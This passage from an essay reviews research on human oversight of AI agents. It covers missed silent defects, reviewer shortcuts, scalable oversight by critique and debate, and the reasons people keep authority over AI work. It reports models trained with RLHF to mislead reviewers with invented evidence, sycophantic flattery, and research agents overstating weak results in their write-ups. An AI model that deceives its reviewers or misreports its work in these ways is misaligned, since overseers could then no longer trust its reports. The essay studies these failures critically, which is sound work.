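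The experiment also tested, on a small scale, whether a visible failure restores attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert for a short time. But the second group had only six people, and fading attention doesn't explain a rate that low. People who had not yet reached that round's visible failure fixed about 39% of silent defects, so the second group should have fixed roughly the same share if their attention had faded. A correct task right after a failure might be especially reassuring, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

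The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect 75% of the time but fixed one that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable only 8% of the time. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, four of the six tasks started with faulty code, and people who find errors that often have more reason to be suspicious than users of a good agent.

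Nobody in the study used a different interface or reviewed code written by a person, so the study can't show how much of the problem comes from the interface. Just as many people might have missed the same defects when reviewing a colleague's work. The study does show that passing checks and a finished-looking result are weak evidence that the work is correct, and a coding agent's interface displays these most prominently.

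### How developers oversee agents at work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents in their jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the habits the developers described may partly reflect how people work at that company.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put their effort into the stages before and after. Some listed files that the agent must never delete or wrote standing instructions about the project. Many planned the job with the agent and divided it into small pieces that they could test separately. Because each piece was quick and fairly simple, they saw little need to watch. This was sensible at the time, but it offers less protection when an agent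 runs all night.

Taking over from an agent halfway through a task can be difficult, and a developer may have to abandon the work. One developer found that better information didn't get an agent back on track once it had gone wrong, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers did most of their oversight after the agent had finished, and they used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, relied on passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed files and summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said every line of the code "looked legit".

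Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably consider these shortcuts necessary, because agents produce more than people can examine in full. But the shortcuts work best on failures that leave some visible sign, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the built-in tests. The work may also be flawed even when the plan is sound. Even a careful reader of the plan for the shop's order page would not have learned that the database stored dates as text.

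Some developers did read everything. One approved every line of any serious software, because colleagues would later make decisions that relied on the developer knowing how it worked. Others described how quickly they lost touch with code they had not written. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code was organised. If the software had been failing, the developer would have had to do this under pressure.

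There is also evidence that having AI do the writing can leave people more time to check it. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that programmers with AI assistance got through the early stages of a task faster and had more time left to check for and fix errors. Of the 16 who had the AI write the code, 11 then examined it by hand to see whether it was good and followed their intended approach. This weakens the idea that AI users generally stop checking, but it doesn't show that they find the errors, since most participants in the experiment on silent defects also checked.

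### What experienced users do differently

Perhaps people only need time to learn how to oversee an agent. The best evidence for this is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February study mentioned earlier in which experienced users approved fewer actions but interrupted the agent more. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

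Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched to monitoring and may have a better sense of when to step in. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the intervention rate rose by only four percentage points but nearly doubled.

More interruption doesn't by itself show better oversight. People interrupt for many reasons, and these were the most common in a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

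| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Only the largest category clearly includes users catching mistakes, and it also covers users who forgot to mention something at the start. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow may be paying attention, but hasn't necessarily noticed an error.

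Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn, which creates more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic later found that a typical message led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when they seemed to be an expert. Expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if the two matched exactly, new users would interrupt once in every 100 actions and experienced users once in about 130, making the apparent increase in vigilance a slight decrease.

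Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that manual approval was the default at the time, which pushed new users towards it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start, because those who disliked supervising an agent had probably quit before then.

The data don't include a count of the mistakes that users could have caught, which researchers could get by planting errors. Without that count, a high rate of interruption could mean that people are alert or that the agent is doing badly. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Given that improvement, the drop in interventions doesn't show that the staff had become worse overseers.

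### Where the comparison with plants and cockpits fails

Unlike plant operators and pilots, users of AI agents can pause the work and often undo it. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a request sets off ten actions and the irreversible ones are spread evenly, about one request in 13 would still include an irreversible action. Claude did the classifying, and it could see only limited context for each action. Even so, users have time to correct most of what agents do.

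Being able to undo something helps only if the user knows it is wrong. A developer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, but has no reason to after a silent failure. By the time somebody notices, other people may have built on the mistake. Pausing has a similar limit, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study decided for themselves when to hand in their work and still missed most of the silent defects.

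An agent can also ask questions, while the controller in a 1983 plant could do little more than raise an alarm. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping on its own was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). This brings the user back when there is a specific decision to make, with an explanation of why it matters. But an agent asks only about uncertainties it has detected, and the agent that used one fly to represent a whole group treated the task as done.

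Users can change the job itself, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did by dividing it into small pieces, whereas a refinery operator can't make the refinery smaller. Users also know better than any outside reviewer what they want from the work. These advantages make current interfaces better than the comparison with a cockpit suggests, especially for correcting a misunderstood request or responding to a visible failure.

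In other ways, users are worse off than plant operators, because most lack the operators' training and assigned role. Faas and colleagues describe oversight in general as a deliberate activity that organisations often assign explicitly, and argue that routine approval provides no oversight. By that standard, many users of AI products are not overseeing them, and may not know that anyone expects them to.

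Users also want the result, which gives them a reason to stop checking. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another knew they weren't evaluating the AI's work and blamed a lack of discipline. A third began checking properly only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees also made reasonable choices, such as checking important work more carefully than trivial work. Most AI products let checking depend on the user's mood or deadline, which can't be allowed in a control room.

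Lack of training seems to matter most when something goes wrong. Anthropic reported in June that in Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, apparent novices at the task reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. People may therefore have looked more expert partly because they were handling the problem well.

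The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the subject of the work. An accountant who had never used Python could rank as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts had to enforce and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case. For the coding work in these sessions, a fair grasp of the subject was enough to gain most of the benefit of expertise. In the troubled sessions, 60% of novices achieved at least part of what they wanted, compared with about 80% of users from intermediate to expert level.

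## Can people judge work that is beyond their own ability?

In the Claude Code sessions just described, a fair grasp of the subject gave users most of the benefit of expertise. That level of knowledge may not be enough once the AI is better at the subject than they are.

Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in automated plants. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than an operator, consider more factors and apply its criteria more accurately. The operator therefore can't check, while the plant is running, that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions. Bainbridge asked which decisions the operator should accept in that case, and called the operator's job "an impossible task".

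The argument depends on three claims: that the machine decides better than the person, that judging a decision takes as much ability as making it, and that a person has to do the judging. People who think automation makes the human more important dispute that the machine always decides better, since it may be better at routine decisions but worse at the unusual ones it hands back. People who would replace human approval with automated checks deny that a person has to do the judging. People who want to redesign the overseer's work think judging a decision takes less ability than making it, so long as overseers have time, evidence and suitable tools.

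### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Checking is easy because the test doesn't depend on how anybody found the answer. A wrong answer can be just as easy to expose. In the experiment on silent defects, someone who couldn't have written the program could have found the billing error by testing it with a charge and an equal refund.

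Omissions are harder to catch than other faults because the checker first has to think of what might be missing. Checking for them can take as long as doing the work. For example, a reviewer would have to repeat the search to be sure that a report has not missed an important study.

In mathematics, software can now do nearly all the checking. A proof assistant such as Lean requires a proof written in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and the computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues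 (2026) cite this formally verified work as an example of what the most advanced models can do.

People can know that a proof is valid without being able to find it or even follow it, if a proof checker confirms it. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. A proof checker can confirm either result, but readers have to judge which one answers the question they had in mind.

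A policy memo has no equivalent test. Suppose an AI recommends that a city charge drivers to enter its centre. An official can check the traffic figures and the arithmetic, but can't observe the same city both with and without the charge. They also have to weigh quieter streets against the cost to people who drive to work at night. And they can't tell from the memo alone whether it leaves out a better option.

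Research conclusions can be nearly as hard to settle. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that the conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process. Some of that disagreement arises because conferences assign papers to reviewers who don't know the subject well. Still, it shows how uncertain people's judgement can be, even about work done by other people.

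AI has improved fastest on tasks whose success is easy to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Training is a likely cause. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, which works best when a computer can calculate the scores.

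Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, which included tasks that call for judgement. The models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

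If this gap is real, Bainbridge's argument is less worrying for now. Where AI is far ahead of people, software can often check its work, and where no test exists, people are more likely to be as good as the AI. But the gap may be hard to measure, because people may be unable to judge open-ended work that is better than their own. When METR's staff decide whether an evaluation designed by a model is useful, they could fail a model that understands evaluations better than they do, because they might not recognise a good one. So if AI overtakes people at open-ended work, tests of this kind may be slow to show it.

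### What people add to an AI's work

Researchers can measure whether human judgement improves an AI's results by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

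The outcome depended heavily on which that was. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the person. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. These two tasks come from a single study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
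|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. The hotel result is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but a company that cared only about accuracy would have done better using the AI alone.

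The problem gets harder as AI improves, because a reviewer can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones:

change in accuracy = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors. If the AI is right 73% of the time, this adds 13.5 percentage points to its accuracy, and the reviewer does more good than harm unless they spoil more than about 18% of the right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the corrections add only half a point, and the reviewer does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one right answer in 200.

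This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An overseer who delays 20 harmless payments to stop one theft may still be worth having. Overseers can also ask for more evidence instead of overruling the AI, but few of these experiments allowed that.

Generative AI hasn't changed the general pattern. In an October follow-up in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but still 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone.

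Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, though this finding was exploratory and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The finding fits the idea of redesigning the overseer's job, since a person might be more useful handling the parts they do best than judging everything.

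People may be able to judge some parts of an AI's work even when the AI is better overall. Kelly and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related questions. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The results show that a person may be able to catch mistakes made by a system that is far better than they are at mathematics. They don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary work, since the researchers chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising.

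### Judging open-ended research

To study harder judgements, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to an AI model, and additional computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or selected by hand, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

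The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models might do better, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for their view of the gap.

The reviewers' expertise matters more for oversight than their verdict, because each had spent months on the question the agent was trying to answer. The study shows that experts can judge open-ended work when they have already done the equivalent work themselves, which is nearly the opposite of judging work beyond their ability. Reviewing also took so much expert time that the researchers could study only two papers. A company that used agents to avoid months of research couldn't check every result this way.

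Work can be easier to judge when there is a known result to compare it with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. The researchers knew this because they could measure both methods on the same scale. Someone with only the write-up would have had to trust it or repeat the experiments.

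People at AI companies still contribute to most of the code that AI writes. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that humans remain involved in AI research as parts of it become automated.

*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that 88.1% of changes were not fully autonomous, meaning that they took three or more rounds of human instruction. The figure depends on how much instruction people gave, not on whether the AI needed correcting. It would include a change for which a programmer sent four messages about the colour of a button, but not one in which a single message prevented a serious error. It is therefore good evidence that people still direct the work, but weak evidence that they catch the AI's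 mistakes.

### Approval as a training signal

Human judgement also shapes what AI systems become. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This works well if people prefer answers because they are right. But people can only reward what looks right to them:

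approval rate = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 55%. If training leaves the share of right answers unchanged but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that people approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 70%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

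The feedback loop described earlier, in which tired users approve fluent plans and training then produces more of them, is still a hypothesis, but there is evidence for parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite a study in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them more often than other people would.

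In the best-known experiment on the training step, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the results. Training made people more likely to accept the models' work but didn't make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some of the trained models' arguments used invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of their programs were harder to read and failed in ways that the reviewers' own tests didn't catch.

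The experiment shows that training can make errors more convincing even if nobody intends it. However, the models were weak by today's standards, and the time limit made careful checking difficult. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare tired reviewers with alert ones, so the experiment doesn't show that fatigue starts the process.

OpenAI faced a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users noticed the flattery within days, but a convincing error in a long report would probably take longer to find.

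Mitchell and colleagues want developers to keep using human feedback but compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people are judging. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. If it does, the agent might be adapting to the fatigue or contributing to it, and developers would need an experiment to distinguish the two.

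### Using AI to help people judge AI

Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people evaluate AI, so that human judgement can keep up with more capable systems. One method is critique, in which a model looks for faults in another model's work and explains them to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that models caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported errors that weren't there. People working with a critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. So the people mainly helped by rejecting bad criticism, which is easier than finding the faults.

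In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides between them. The hope is that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend, so a judge can recognise the right answer even if they couldn't have found it alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

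That result is encouraging, but the judges mainly lacked information. The debaters could quote the story to support their claims, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A judge who cannot understand the evidence is in a harder position. In the study by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, reading an AI's arguments for both answers to difficult questions did not improve people's overall accuracy.

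*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows, using AI models as both overseers and the systems they oversaw. It measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. When the overseer was 400 points weaker in general ability, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. These were simplified games with no people in them, so the percentages can't be applied to real work. The results suggest that debate may help more than asking a weaker overseer to inspect the work, and that no method will work equally well for every task.

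The results from 2026 are mixed. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems that human experts found later. An AI reviewer could therefore have warned a non-expert that the two papers deserved rejection. But the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these papers. The criticism did little to improve the work, because the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

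Other AI reviewers have been more lenient. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by AI agents that AI reviewers rated as favourable or borderline for a workshop. Nobody had calibrated those ratings against human decisions, so they don't show whether the papers were good. METR's finding about philosophical arguments suggests that AI may be a weaker critic in the very cases where people have no test to rely on.

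*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of human judgement that relies on AI. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the studies and extracted the figures behind the averages given above. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and had an agent from a different family of models check more papers. The two systems mostly agreed, but the researchers point out that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement doesn't prove that either was right. Anyone who uses the results is trusting the agents' reading of 420 papers and a fairly small human audit.

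Scalable oversight can restore a person's ability to judge work when it gives them something they can check for themselves. A critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, or a debater might quote the sentence that contradicts a claim. The person can then check that evidence without trusting the model that found it. If the critic says only that an argument is weak, and the person can't tell whether the criticism is sound, they are trusting the critic instead of the system that made the argument.

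Moving trust to a checker may still be sensible. A mathematician who relies on Lean trusts a small program with fixed rules that many people have examined, which is safer than trusting 10,000 agents. Using another language model as the checker is harder to justify, because it can share the first model's blind spots. Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI is falling behind what AI can do, and calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Formal checks can cover only what somebody can state precisely, so they would help with the arithmetic in the policy memo but not with deciding how much quiet streets are worth.

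### Reasons for human authority other than accuracy

That last decision belongs to people because they set goals, give consent and take responsibility, whether or not they are better at predicting traffic. Much of the argument about oversight assumes that people are included because they catch errors, but their authority also comes from these roles. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 analysis that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation.

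Setting a goal means choosing what to aim for and what to sacrifice. The owner of the shop with the order page may want the fastest possible site, or one that a part-time employee can maintain. An AI may be better than the owner at building either, but that doesn't oblige the owner to accept its preference. Even if the AI could save the owner some time by predicting their choice perfectly, the choice would still count because it was the owner's.

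Consent works differently, because it protects the people a decision affects. A surgeon usually knows far better than the patient whether an operation will help, but still needs the patient's permission to operate. The patient doesn't have to check the surgeon's technique. Similarly, a person can refuse to let an AI agent read their bank records, even if the agent is right that this would save them money. Consent also has to come from the right person, so a manager who approves an AI system that monitors staff has not consented on the staff's behalf.

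Responsibility requires someone who can explain a decision, correct it and face the consequences. A hospital director may be responsible for AI diagnoses without being able to read a scan. The director can decide which system to buy, demand evidence that it works, pay for independent tests and stop using it if patients come to harm. Someone held responsible without such powers becomes the moral crumple zone described earlier. This is a reason to assign responsibility to the people who control the system, who often aren't the people clicking "approve".

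None of these reasons requires a person to approve every step. Someone can set a goal at the start, consent to a limited range of actions and keep the power to withdraw that consent. These reasons also don't show that errors will be found. For example, a bank may have a good reason to keep a human signature on loan decisions so that applicants have someone to appeal to, but it still needs separate evidence that its decisions are accurate.

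People can keep authority over a decision without being the better judge of it, but they can't exercise that authority well without a truthful account of what they are deciding. A patient doesn't need to know how to operate but does need to understand the risks, and a shop owner who approves a plan needs to know roughly what it will do. If people get that understanding from the AI's own summary, and training has made the summary more persuasive than accurate, they may approve something they would otherwise have refused.
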